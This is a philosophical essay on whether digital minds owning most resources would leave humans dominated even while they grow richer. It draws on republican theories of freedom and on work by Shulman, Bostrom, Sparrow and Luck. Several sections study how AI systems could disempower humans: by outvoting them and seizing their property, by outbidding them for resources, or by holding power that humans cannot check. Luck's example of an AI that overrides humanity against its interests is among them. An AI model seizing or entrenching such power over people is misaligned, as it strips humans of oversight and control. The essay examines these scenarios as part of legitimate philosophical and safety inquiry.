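# Shrinking human share of resources as loss of power and exposure to domination

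## The argument and the case it is about

The human share of resources is the fraction of all wealth, land, energy and other means that humans own. Only humans have ever owned things, so their share has always been 100%. Advanced artificial intelligence could change that if it produces digital minds (machine minds that have, or may have, interests that count morally) and those minds come to own things. Digital minds could multiply faster than humans and live on less. Their work could make every human much richer in absolute terms while the human share falls to almost nothing. The worry is that people with a tiny share have little to bargain with, and little protection if others later decide to take what they have. It is less clear whether that exposure harms anyone if nobody ever takes anything.

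### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compared three ways of dividing up everything there is:

- (A) humans get all of it;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get all of it;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

A super-beneficiary is a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might qualify. For example, a mind on fast hardware could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and its designers could leave out the boredom that dulls human pleasures. It might also use little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

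The list also includes fast copying, which fits the definition badly. Mathers points out in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that if digital minds were numerous, they would together have most of the world's well-being, but it wouldn't follow that any one of them was more efficient than a human. This seems right, and it matters for the question of power because a digital majority, meaning digital minds that outnumber or outweigh humans in population, votes or resources, could threaten humans even if it included no super-beneficiaries.

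Policy C looks good from two very different standpoints. For total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, C is about 0.01% worse than B. Shulman and Bostrom think C may also be at least 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the economy so large that 0.01% of it would be an enormous fortune. So they find it attractive, in advance, to accept a lower chance of A and of B in exchange for a higher chance of C. This trade hedges against moral error, and parties with different values could all accept it.

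The argument depends heavily on the 90% figure, and Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom never spell out the reasoning behind it. Presumably it rests on diminishing marginal utility, the idea that past some point more wealth does little for a person. How well this supports the figure depends on how fast the benefit declines. Suppose that every tenfold rise in wealth adds the same amount to a human life, and that the economy grows a millionfold. Policy A then gives humans six such steps above today's level. Policy C gives them two, a third of A's gain, and the economy would have to grow by a factor of $10^{40}$ before C delivered 90% of A's gain. If well-being instead has a ceiling that very rich people nearly reach, A and C are almost equal after millionfold growth. Shulman leans towards the ceiling view. In a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national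 security after AGI (Part 1)* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), he said that very little wealth would secure a very high standard of living for all existing humans, and that the rest would mostly serve other aims, such as environmental ones or having many descendants.

Shulman and Bostrom write that describing such a future is easier than finding an arrangement that "stably avoids one party trampling the other ex post". This could happen without violence. Ordinary democratic principles would give a digital supermajority control over transfer payments and the system of property rights, so it could vote to undo policy C. Equal treatment could also harm humans. If the state pays everyone the same basic income and digital minds copy themselves quickly, the payment falls towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which is less than a human needs. In the interview Shulman said that humans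 require "some degree of stable favouritism", for example an endowment that no later government can tax away. For minds running a million times faster than humans, keeping the promise not to tax it for one calendar year would feel like keeping it for a million years. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to keep the promise, though whether this would work is a separate question.

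### A richer and smaller humanity

It helps to fix a case in which nothing else goes wrong. Humans start out owning everything. The economy grows a millionfold, and humans end up with 0.01% of it, so their absolute holdings change by a factor of

$$10^{6} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{2}.$$

In this case, humans own a hundred times as much as before, but their share of all wealth is ten thousand times smaller. The human population stays the same size, and each person's holdings grow a hundredfold. The share fell because the digital part of the economy outgrew the human part, and nobody took anything from anyone. Digital minds now hold 9,999 times as much as humans do, and could match all human wealth by setting aside about a ten-thousandth of their own.

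Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which humans keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but lose relative influence over the economy. They contrast it with absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. The running example assumes that absolute disempowerment does not occur, so the hundredfold gain is a gain in what humans can buy, including food and housing. Kulveit and colleagues think that relative disempowerment would still be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards ends of its own choosing. That complaint differs from the one at issue here, since someone could regret having so little say over distant galaxies and still be and feel safe at home.

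### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that humans in this example suffer a harm goes as follows.

1. When humans' resource share falls far enough, their leverage falls too.
2. When humans have little leverage, the digital majority has uncontrolled power to take what they hold.
3. Exposure to such power is bad for humans even if nobody ever takes anything.
4. So the fall in share harms humans, even though each of them is richer.

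Leverage is what a party can withhold from another, or the losses it can impose, if the two fail to agree. It matters because bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if bargaining failed. Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) traces human leverage over AI to two sources: the AI's dependence on what humans supply, and the losses humans could impose on it if talks broke down. Neither is a share of resources. In Mohseni's model, a small group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere does well, while identical groups that compete to supply the same input get no more than their disagreement point.

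So premise 1 is not true by definition. A smaller share probably reduces leverage mainly by reducing the losses humans could impose relative to what the AI can produce, which is the quantity Mohseni measures. If those losses grow in line with human holdings, then in the running example they rise a hundredfold while the economy grows a millionfold, and this source of leverage shrinks by the same factor as the human share. The assumption could easily fail, since some sabotage takes few resources. Bargaining models and experiments with weak bargainers are the natural evidence on this step.

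Growth does not by itself protect humans, though Mohseni agrees that it greatly reduces the share of resources needed to support them. In the formula he uses for calculations, humans after a millionfold rise in productivity need only a millionth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and the humans in the running example have a hundred times that. But needing so little does not give an AI that does not care about humans a reason to provide for them. If it also does not need them and has nothing to fear from them, any resources it leaves them, however small the amount, are a loss by its own standards.

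Premise 2 moves from weak leverage to uncontrolled power, meaning power that neither the people subject to it nor any rules protecting them can reliably check. The power in question is expropriation, which means taking a holder's property without consent or adequate compensation, by force or by changing the law. Many people with little leverage today face little risk of this. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that it may be too fatalistic to worry, as many do, that a basic income would rest on a fragile equilibrium once citizens' labour has lost most of its value. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to destitute, disabled and elderly people whose labour has little market value. The rich mostly go along with this because each expects to be punished for not paying, and the others' taxes fund the punishment.

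That is evidence that weakness does not automatically lead to dispossession. It may not apply to a digital majority, though, because elderly people vote and most taxpayers expect to be old one day, whereas digital minds will not become human. Closer comparisons are the historical record of groups whose share collapsed and field studies of owners with insecure title.

### What "harm" means in the conclusion

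Harming people, in the sense used here, means making them worse off in some respect than they would otherwise have been. Wronging them means treating them in a way they have a claim against. Someone can do one without the other. A man who plays with explosives in his basement plausibly wrongs his neighbours even if nothing ever goes off, but whether he also makes their lives worse is a separate question.

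Because of the phrase "in some respect", the conclusion could be true even if humans were better off overall than they are now. A hundredfold gain in wealth, for example, could outweigh a loss of safety. But their situation can also be compared with a different future. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think there is a plausible case, if not the strongest one, for leaving incumbent humanity in control of a significant fraction of resources, such as 10%. After millionfold growth, that would be a hundred thousand times today's holdings. Compared with that future, the humans in the running example have less wealth as well as less leverage.

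Premise 3 also requires harm to the individual people who live through the decline in the human share. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point with the eighteenth-century aristocracy. As a class it lost its dominance to industry, but many aristocrats personally gained from the change and some became industrialists. Loyalty to the human species might make a shrinking human share feel like a defeat, but that would not show that it harms individuals.

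### Three ways to read premise 3

The simplest reading treats exposure as expected future loss. Digital minds might one day use their power, and the size of the loss multiplied by its probability counts against the arrangement now. A 1% chance of total loss each year compounds to about 55% over eighty years. Bostrom and Shulman fear a greater risk. If wars, revolutions and expropriations keep coming at historically typical intervals, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. This is a strong reason to care about exposure, and the frequency of past expropriations bears on it directly. But it does not establish premise 3 as stated, because if eighty years pass and nobody takes anything, the humans will have faced a danger but lost nothing to it.

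Perhaps, then, security is part of well-being, so that a precarious life goes worse even if the threatened harm never happens. Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, tests this idea with a case in which three women have their hearts examined at thirty. Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30% chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect, but because of a laboratory mix-up nobody ever finds out. Carol is healthy and knows it. All three live outwardly identical lives and die in a car accident at forty, Ava and Bao having survived the defect against odds of about 35 to 1. Ava's fear plausibly made her life worse. Comparing Bao with Carol is harder, because Bao bore a pure risk, meaning one that never materialises and causes no fear or other side effect.

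Herington distinguishes the actual probability of keeping some good, a person's belief about that probability, and the feeling of calm assurance. He concludes that the belief and the feeling can contribute directly to well-being, but that the probability itself does not. If he is right, humans who understood and dreaded their position would be harmed, while those who never thought about it would not. Field studies can show whether insecure owners are afraid or plan less, but whether Bao's life was worse than Carol's is a matter for philosophical argument.

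Herington's cases deliberately involve risks that come from the world rather than from other agents. Some philosophers think this leaves out the most important feature of exposure, which is that it is a bad relation between two parties. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker speak freely. The worker can still speak only because the employer permits it. Pettit calls this domination, an idea central to the republican theory of freedom. A person is dominated when another agent has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, whether or not the agent uses that power and whether or not the person knows about it. On this view, the position of humans in the running example would be objectionable even if the digital majority were so kind that the chance of expropriation was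 almost zero and no human worried about it. The view leaves open whether domination makes those humans' lives go worse or only gives them a complaint, and premise 3 requires that it make their lives go worse.

Pettit contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who objects to subordination, a wider category that includes simply having less power than others. Establishing subordination doesn't require showing that anyone could take anything, but it still takes more than a shrinking share. Kolodny thinks subordination holds only between individual natural persons in genuine relationships, and only where the inequality registers with them in some way, as when the weaker party submits or the stronger one welcomes the gap.

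## When a smaller share amounts to domination

Pettit's complaint is the closer of the two to premise 2, because it concerns unchecked power rather than rank. Its model case is slavery. Roman republicans held that a slave with a kindly master was still unfree, since the slave could do as he liked only as long as the master allowed it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit finds the same problem in a marriage where law or custom gives the husband powers over his wife, even if he wishes he didn't have them.

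Pettit explains the flaw by extending an image from Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century philosopher of liberty. Berlin compared options to doors and thought that a choice is free when every door is open, including those the chooser doesn't want to use. Pettit agrees that every door must be open, but he adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them whenever he liked and so far hasn't. People can still go wherever they want, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit therefore thinks freedom also requires that no one have the power to shut the doors at will.

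### What counts as domination

One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, penalizing it (for example, with a fine for speaking out), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Uncontrolled power is traditionally called "arbitrary". Pettit stresses that this means unchecked rather than unjust, so a dictator who interferes only for good reasons still has arbitrary power. He adds that agents that don't know they could interfere do not yet have the power to do so.

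Domination comes in degrees. According to Pettit, it depends partly on what kind of interference is possible, whether the ability to interfere is lasting or brief, like a mugger's, and how much difficulty or danger the interfering agent would face. Leverage affects this last factor, because strikes, lawsuits and sabotage make interference more difficult or dangerous and so make the power to interfere less discretionary. If the losses humans can impose shrink in step with their share, a digital majority restrained only by the threat of those losses would become almost unrestrained. If courts or constitutional rules restrained it instead, the fall in share would not directly weaken that restraint.

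For Pettit, people have a serious complaint about someone else's power to block their choices only if those choices are basic liberties. These are the choices people need to function in their own society, such as speaking, associating, moving about, changing jobs, and owning and trading under accepted property rules. Everyone must be able to exercise them at the same time, so nobody has a basic liberty to take whatever they please.

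Under Pettit's eyeball test, people count as free when their basic liberties are secure enough that they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test is objective because the reason must be a good one, so a timid person with solid legal protection passes and a defiant slave fails. So humans in the running example could fail the test even if they were content, and anxious ones could pass it if their protections were sound.

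### Harrington on property and power

None of this mentions how much anyone owns, but an earlier republican, James Harrington, thought that political power follows the balance of property, above all property in land. He made the argument in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), a plan for an English republic under an invented name. In his account, if one man owns about three quarters of a country, he is its absolute monarch. If a nobility owns that much, the monarch shares power with the nobles. If land is so widely spread that no small group outweighs the rest, the country is a commonwealth.

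In Harrington's account, someone who lacks bread serves whoever will feed him, and an army, which also has to be fed, obeys whoever owns the pastures. He argues that a government out of line with the balance of property can survive by force for a while, but the mismatch eventually destroys it, and a militia out of line with that balance also collapses.

The digital minds in the running example own 99.99% of everything, far more than Harrington's three quarters. His point about bread hardly applies to the humans, who are a hundred times richer than before and have plenty to live on, but his point about armies might. Machines that did the policing and soldiering would need energy, chips and repairs, and the digital economy would presumably supply most of these. A constitution that humans wrote while they owned everything would then depend on enforcers whom humans no longer supported.

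But Harrington also describes weak powers that profited from stronger ones and landless people who ruled. The king of Denmark, whom he considers no great prince, could charge the greatest princes a toll because he controlled the Sound, the strait into the Baltic. The Mamluks, a foreign military caste, governed Egypt but didn't dare settle on its land, because owning land would have merged their interests with the country's. Harrington treats both as foreign or provincial rule, in which discipline or a good position can give more power than land does. He adds that the richest people in a province are the ones its rulers least admit to government. So the percentage humans own may matter less than whether they are poor citizens of a shared commonwealth or subjects in a province of someone else's.

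### Poor and free, rich and dominated

*Oceana* distinguishes wealth from freedom most clearly in a reply to Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes had scoffed that a man in Lucca, a small Italian republic with the word LIBERTAS on its towers, had no more liberty than he would have had in Constantinople. Harrington answered that the sultan could take even the greatest pasha's estate and head whenever he liked, while the poorest Lucchese with a bit of land answered only to the law.

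Pettit's theory keeps this separation. Everyone can have the same secure liberty to travel though only some can afford a private plane, and the same liberty to speak though only some have access to the mass media. People must be equally secure against one another, but their wealth needs to be equal only as far as that security requires. Pettit (2006) likewise thinks republican freedom puts important limits on property and market exchange without implying that property is theft.

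A small share, which almost everyone has, is therefore not sufficient for domination. In a country of fifty million people with perfectly equal wealth, each person owns a fifty-millionth of the total, but this doesn't put anyone at another's mercy.

A small share isn't necessary for domination either. Under policy A, humans own everything. But if digital minds ran the banks, the power grid and the police as unpaid staff, and no human could stop them from freezing any account they chose, humans would be dominated despite their 100% share. By the same reasoning, raising the human share from 0.01% to 10% wouldn't make humans any freer unless the extra wealth bought some check on the minds that could take it.

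A small share can still matter indirectly. The law kept Harrington's Lucchese safe, but Harrington also thought that equal estates produce equal power and that a form of government doesn't last long once the balance of property it rests on has changed. If he was right, a commonwealth that gives an equal say to people who own 0.01% of everything is unlikely to last, and the laws that protect them could disappear with it. This is a causal claim that can be tested against history, and even if it is true, a small share would be a possible cause of domination rather than part of what domination is.

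Pettit also tolerates inequality only within limits. He thinks that poverty, ill health and one-sided bargaining positions more or less ensure that some people come under the control of others, and that passing the eyeball test probably requires a lot of redistribution. A hundredfold gain in wealth removes ordinary poverty but leaves one-sided bargaining positions in place.

Greater absolute wealth might not even be enough to secure free status, because the basic liberties vary with a society's technology, and people now need far more than a free Roman could expect. Suppose that people came to need an AI lawyer as good as the other side's to hold their own in court, and that digital litigants bid up the price of legal help a thousandfold. Humans with a hundred times their old wealth could then afford only a tenth as much legal help as before. The value of goods like this depends on how much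 people have compared with their opponents, so rising absolute holdings don't make up for a falling share.

### Sparrow's friendly master and Luck's God

The AI counterpart of the kindly master is a superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability in nearly every domain, that reliably cares about people. Many researchers hope to build one, but Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks that even if they succeed, the result would be a disaster for human freedom. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, remarked in 1970 that with luck the machines might keep humans as pets, and Sparrow replies that pets are still pets when their owners are kind.

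Sparrow considers several ways a superintelligence might avoid dominating people. An AI that interfered with people only for their own good would be a benevolent dictator. An AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would be better, but republicans also require rulers to stop when they fail to convince those they rule. The ultimate guarantee that a government will stop is that its citizens can overthrow it, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that humans couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. An AI that would never want to harm anyone could still do so if it wanted to. Only an AI that was incapable of wanting to harm people would leave their freedom intact, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a mind with such limits would be a genuine agent. He concludes that people who think superintelligence is a real prospect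 have strong reason to halt the research leading to it.

Sparrow's strongest argument is about benevolence. If cruelty was not the only thing wrong with slavery, then guaranteed kindness would not fix everything wrong with it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to keep their promises to humans. On Sparrow's view, that would give humans a kind master, unless the minds could also never come to want something else.

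He is less convincing on why a superintelligence would have to be a master. He argues that humans couldn't have a relationship of equals with it because they would not be its equals. But people can pass the eyeball test with others who are much cleverer or richer than they are, since the test requires equal security. So his argument assumes that nothing could check a superintelligence. This may be true of a single one facing only humans, but it is less obvious for a society of billions of digital minds, which might enforce rules against one another. The argument also makes humans' share of wealth irrelevant, because if superior intelligence confers unstoppable power, humans who own 90% of everything are no freer than humans who own 0.01%.

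Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tested the argument by restating it in steps: people should want to be free, so they should want nothing to dominate them, so they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then replaced the superintelligence with God, roughly following the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being whose goodness follows from its knowledge and freedom.

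Sparrow's points each seem to apply to God. God's goodness is not a check that humans control, nobody could remove God from power, and humans could hardly look God in the eye as equals. God also can't form an immoral desire, yet people don't usually deny that God is an agent for that reason, so an AI that couldn't form unfriendly desires might be an agent too. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should apparently hope that God does not exist.

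Some people would accept that conclusion, so the comparison won't persuade them. Luck also argues directly that Sparrow's starting point is too strong. He imagines that AI-made technologies have made humanity so decadent and fearful that it sets out to destroy or subdue every alien civilisation that might rival it. The attack goes ahead unless humanity's AI can act against human interests. If it can, it stops the attack, and the outcome is better even though the AI dominates humanity. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because children would otherwise miss out on intimacy and adequate care. He thinks people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while someone can still stop them when that is right.

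Luck is surely right that freedom can lose out to other values, but it doesn't follow that domination isn't bad. Saving the aliens' lives may justify the decadent humans' loss of freedom, but that loss is still bad. Preventing the attack may not require domination, either. Pettit thinks that even prisoners can keep the status of free persons if they live under the same system of security as everyone else. An authority with a rule-bound power to prevent massacres, and no power to do as it pleased with anyone's house or savings, could therefore stop the attack without dominating anybody.

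The God comparison is a stronger objection to Sparrow's argument, because it shows how heavily the argument relies on the words "if it wanted to" even when they apply to a being that could never want to. But no one knows how to build such a being, and Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have power over people.

### If only the odds matter

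Other critics deny that unused power takes away freedom at all. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that people are unfree in proportion to how likely someone is to actually interfere with them, according to *Being Free, Feeling Free*. Rogue police officers, muggers and dictators with nuclear bombs could attack almost anyone. If that alone made people unfree, nobody would ever be free, even under the rule of law.

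Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, discusses an example of this kind from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. In 1990s Ukraine, a former Soviet general keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. He never fires them, and Gaus has never heard of him. Gaus finds it absurd to suppose that his own freedom increased when the general gave up the missiles.

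The probability view has trouble explaining why a slave with a kindly master is unfree. As Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer concede that, on their view, whether anyone will interfere with a slave is a matter of likelihood and contingent fact. Pettit uses an argument of Berlin's against Hobbes that seems to work here too. Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it blocks what they want to do, which implies that a prisoner could free himself by learning to love prison. Similarly, if only the chance of interference counts, a slave could apparently free himself by charming his master.

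Some defenders of the probability view answer this by counting combinations of options. A slave who must flatter his master to stay safe can't be rude and stay safe, so he has lost that combination even if the flattery works. This seems a good reply, and it leaves disagreement only about people who face a power that is unlikely to harm them whatever they do.

In one imaginary society, a kindly digital majority could legally take all human property tomorrow, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that it will. In another, entrenched laws that humans help to enforce prevent this, but there is a 0.1% chance each year that the laws collapse and a seizure follows. Over eighty years, the risk of seizure is about 7.7% in both societies. On the probability view, humans are therefore equally free in both.

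Pettit would disagree. In his September 2026 paper he distinguishes what an existing agent can do from the possibility that some agent will gain a power it now lacks. He thinks both call for concern in proportion to their likelihood, but that people who live with an agent that already has the power have a further reason for concern, however unlikely the agent is to use it. Humans in the society without the laws have this further reason because they keep their homes by permission.

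They plausibly do, and if the risks were equal, someone might well choose the society with the laws. But few people would choose it if its annual risk of seizure were 1%, which makes a seizure more likely than not over a lifetime, and the risk under the kindly majority were still 0.1%. This suggests that the republican complaint is real but that a large enough difference in risk outweighs it.

Bryan instead accepts that the general in Gaus's example makes people less free. Some republicans try to avoid this conclusion by limiting domination to parties who already have a social relationship, which Bryan thinks is ad hoc. He thinks distant threats are useful to consider because they reveal gaps in institutions, such as lax control of weapons or weak international law. He takes the same view of Paul Sagar's example of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, which could sharply raise prices without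 answering to the people it hurts. Sagar finds it implausible that this bare possibility makes everyone in the world unfree, but Bryan accepts that it does. If Bryan is right, legally owning property would not be enough to keep humans free, because digital minds that acted together and sold humans nearly everything they bought could ruin them just by raising prices.

### Kolodny's objection to being beneath someone

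Kolodny thinks republicans have noticed a real wrong but misdescribed it. In *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, Kolodny (2022) tries to explain various everyday political complaints by people's rights against invasion and their interest in better lives. He finds that these leave something unexplained, and conjectures that it comes from a claim against standing beneath another individual. In a 2024 summary of his book *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that fair distribution and natural rights can't explain what this claim explains.

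In Pettit's theory, one person can have lower standing than another because the other has power over them, gets more respect and courtesy for no good reason, or has more power elsewhere, for example over how third parties behave. A falling share could matter directly in the last case. Someone with ten thousand times a neighbour's wealth has far more say over what builders, newspapers and politicians do, even if the law prevents them from touching anything the neighbour owns.

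The conditions on the complaint are demanding, though. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny requires the relation to be ongoing, so a single bad encounter isn't enough. In *Authors Meet The Critics* (2025), he defends the restriction to natural persons by arguing that only they can rank above or below one another. Even a weaker party who feels grateful that the stronger one has not used its power is already submitting to that power. An inequality is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if, for example, it applies only in one setting, is easy to escape, or exists within a deeper relationship of equals.

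Pettit replies that this makes the wrong too easy to remedy. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. On Kolodny's account, as Pettit reads it, Torvald could end her subordination through good will, if he neither used his power nor welcomed having it. Nora could also end it by refusing to submit, and would have herself to blame if she didn't. But the law would still give Torvald the same power, and he could change his mind.

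This objection is strong if Pettit reads Kolodny correctly, but he may make the theory depend more on attitudes than it does. In *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Valliere cites Kolodny's book for the idea that people who discovered an inequality of power that nobody had recognised would sometimes still complain about the period before the discovery. If their complaints would be justified, then power can subordinate people without anyone noticing, and Torvald's good will would not fully solve Nora's problem on Kolodny's theory either.

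Kolodny counters that non-domination is impossible, because there are always people who could band together against any given person. Pettit denies that people who have not yet formed a group can dominate anyone. Their disagreement matters a great deal for whether a digital majority that has never organised itself dominates humans.

### Humans beside digital minds

Suppose, then, that the digital minds in the running example have organised themselves in a democratic state where everyone has one vote and one voter in ten thousand is human. The majority can set property law however it likes. The digital minds are fond of humans and have never voted to take anything from them.

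Pettit accepts that people in a free society will lose votes. They need good reason to think that a decision against them was just tough luck, as when a new prison ends up in their neighbourhood, rather than the work of a hostile or indifferent will. He thinks this requires an equal share in a system of popular control, with entrenched rights that ordinary majorities can't remove. In this state humans have no such rights, so they keep their hundredfold fortunes only as long as the majority allows it. On his theory the state dominates them, and would dominate them just as much if they owned 10% of everything.

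Kolodny's formal requirement is weaker. For him, two voters have equal influence if each would have the same chance of deciding the outcome, supposing that every pattern of other votes were equally likely. Pettit points out that a group can meet this condition and still lose every vote. The humans here would easily meet it. On Kolodny's view, they would therefore have no complaint about the voting system, though he could still object to other things this state might do, because he has further conditions, such as that officials serve only impersonal reasons.

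He could still object to how humans live alongside individual digital minds, if those minds count as natural persons. He contrasts natural persons with collective and artificial persons such as states, which doesn't obviously exclude an individual who runs on a computer. A digital official with its own point of view might qualify, while a million copies acting as a single corporate body probably wouldn't. If digital individuals qualify, humans who deal with them every day and feel thankful for their restraint would be in a relation of inferiority, unless something tempered it. Humans who lived in their own towns and never met a digital mind would not be in that relation, even if they owned the same 0.01%. On Pettit's theory, they would still be dominated after moving away, because the state could take their towns.

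On the probability view, human freedom depends on how likely the state is to take people's savings. A falling human share would reduce that freedom only if it made seizure more likely. Humans could even be freer under a stable digital majority that was well-disposed towards them than they had been under a human government more inclined to take their savings.

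## Whether a majority dominates before it acts

A digital state could decide to take human property and then take it, as a single master could. Without a state, digital minds would be many separate agents, none of which could take anything if the rest objected. Whether they would dominate anyone depends on whether merely being able to act together counts as power. If it does, Kolodny's worry about people who could band together applies to every society.

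### Three masters and a well

Dowding (2011) raised an early version of this difficulty in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) used a closely related difficulty to argue that nobody can ever be free in Pettit's sense.

Simpson starts from Pettit's view that citizens must be able to resist the state by voting, by protesting and, in the last resort, by revolution, because a state strong enough to protect them from one another is also strong enough to oppress them. No citizen can resist the state alone, but many citizens hold that power jointly, even though they have no organisation that makes decisions for them. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers who see a swimmer in trouble. None of them could reach him alone, but they can save him by forming a chain, and they have this ability before anyone has linked arms.

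Citizens who could together overthrow a government could also together attack any one of their neighbours. Either their joint power is real and they dominate every individual, or it isn't and the state dominates everyone because nothing checks it.

Simpson supports this with two cases about a slave with three masters. No master can coerce him alone, but any two could together. In the first case, one master is ready to attack, but the other two are benevolent and refuse to join him. Simpson thinks these two plainly dominate the slave, since he would be in trouble if either changed their mind. In the second case, all three masters are benevolent. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because it would still be prudent for him to flatter them. The cases differ only in what one master wants, and republicans hold that a master's good intentions don't make a slave free.

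In a more realistic case, a Dalit, a member of the castes long treated as untouchable, draws water from a village well in India that higher castes also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched people for this. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off any one attacker, but an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help him attack. The Dalit's safety depends on the bystanders refusing. Now suppose that every villager has come to reject caste, and that the Dalit draws his water without thinking of danger. Simpson argues that republicans must call him unfree even then, since only the villagers' own convictions stop them from attacking him.

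A republican might answer that domination always involves a single will. On the republicans' behalf, Kolodny devised a test of whether interference would happen if one agent wanted to interfere and everyone else's will stayed fixed. By this test, none of the three benevolent masters dominates the slave. But the test also implies that no single holidaymaker can save the swimmer and no single citizen can resist the state. Simpson therefore adds a second test, in which all the members of a group want to interfere by acting together and only outsiders' wills stay fixed. By this test the slave is dominated, but so is everyone else who lives in society, including kings and generals, and this would be true even in a society of saints.

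If Simpson is right, the digital majority in the running example dominates humans before it organises. But by the same reasoning, other humans already dominated each person before digital minds existed, so the fall in the human share wouldn't have made anyone unfree for the first time. Simpson doesn't think this makes such domination trivial. He suspects that people in prosperous, stable countries underrate it because they seldom see crowds act spontaneously. He concludes that freedom must be compatible with living among people who could gang up, as long as their civic virtue reliably stops them.

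### What a capable team needs

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, agree that citizens must be able to resist the state and that self-restraint alone doesn't remove domination. But they deny that every set of people who might conceivably act together is already able to do so.

Their main example is a woman who jogs through a city park every evening. Any two of the people who live nearby could overpower her, though none could do it alone. Lovett and Pettit suppose, in Simpson's favour, that two particular neighbours both want to attack her and would both welcome a partner. These two still can't attack her together, because neither knows about the other. To do so, they would have to meet three conditions:

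1. Each wants the two of them to attack her.
2. Both know that they share this wish, each knows that the other knows, and so on.
3. Both know, in the same mutual way, of a plan for acting on it, such as a time and a place on her route.

Neither can easily find out what the other wants, because in a healthy society a man who asks his neighbours to help him mug a jogger takes a considerable risk.

The first condition isn't necessary for domination, since republicans count power as dominating even when it is unused. Lovett and Pettit therefore consider what would happen if people came to share a wish to interfere. They call those people a capable team if they would know that they shared the wish and would know how to act on it, or at least how to get together and make a plan. Most pairs of neighbours are not a capable team, so the jogger can look any of them in the eye without fear.

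Some crowds of strangers dominate a person before they act. Suppose a black customer walks into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, and everyone else there is white. The others all know that if any one of them orders the customer out, nobody will object, and that they will use force together if the customer refuses. They have no leader and have never discussed it, and perhaps none of them minds the customer drinking a coffee there. They still dominate the customer, because they lack only the wish to force the customer out.

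The same conditions let citizens check a government without dominating each other. If people know that protesters against a coup would find support, they are a capable team against a coup. Someone who tried to raise a mob against a random neighbour would more likely be condemned, so the same people may not be a capable team against that neighbour. Lovett and Pettit admit that citizens who are frightened or indifferent to politics might not be a capable team against the government either.

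### Groups that are nearly capable

The three masters are a harder case for Lovett and Pettit than the jogger's neighbours, because there are only three of them and a single act of defiance by the slave might prompt them to talk. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may then have good reason to fear and defer to them. But they deny that the masters dominate him, because the masters don't yet have the ability he fears they will acquire. They explain that the eyeball test applies only to agents who already have the power to interfere. They compare the test to checking whether a child has recovered from measles by seeing whether the spots have gone, which makes sense only if the child had measles.

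This is consistent, but it makes domination a poorer guide to what people have reason to complain about. A slave with one kindly master has to watch his master's moods, but so does a slave with three kindly masters who need only one conversation to become a capable team. The difference can't matter much to the slave. It may matter more to someone trying to help him, because keeping potential attackers apart can work even when nobody could restrain them once they had combined.

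Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use a small game to show why people may be unable to do together what they all want. Two players each decide whether to help stop a third person from doing something. Helping costs $c$, and the effort succeeds only if both help. Success is worth $v_1$ to the first player and $v_2$ to the second, so player $i$ gets

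- $v_i - c$ if both help,
- $-c$ if only player $i$ helps,
- $0$ if neither helps.

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both greater than $c$, there are two stable outcomes. In the first, both players help because each expects the other to. In the second, neither helps because each expects the other not to, and this remains stable however large $v_1$ and $v_2$ become. Ingham and Lovett hold that a group has the ability to interfere only if its members would do so whenever they all wanted it enough. Players in the second outcome don't have that ability.

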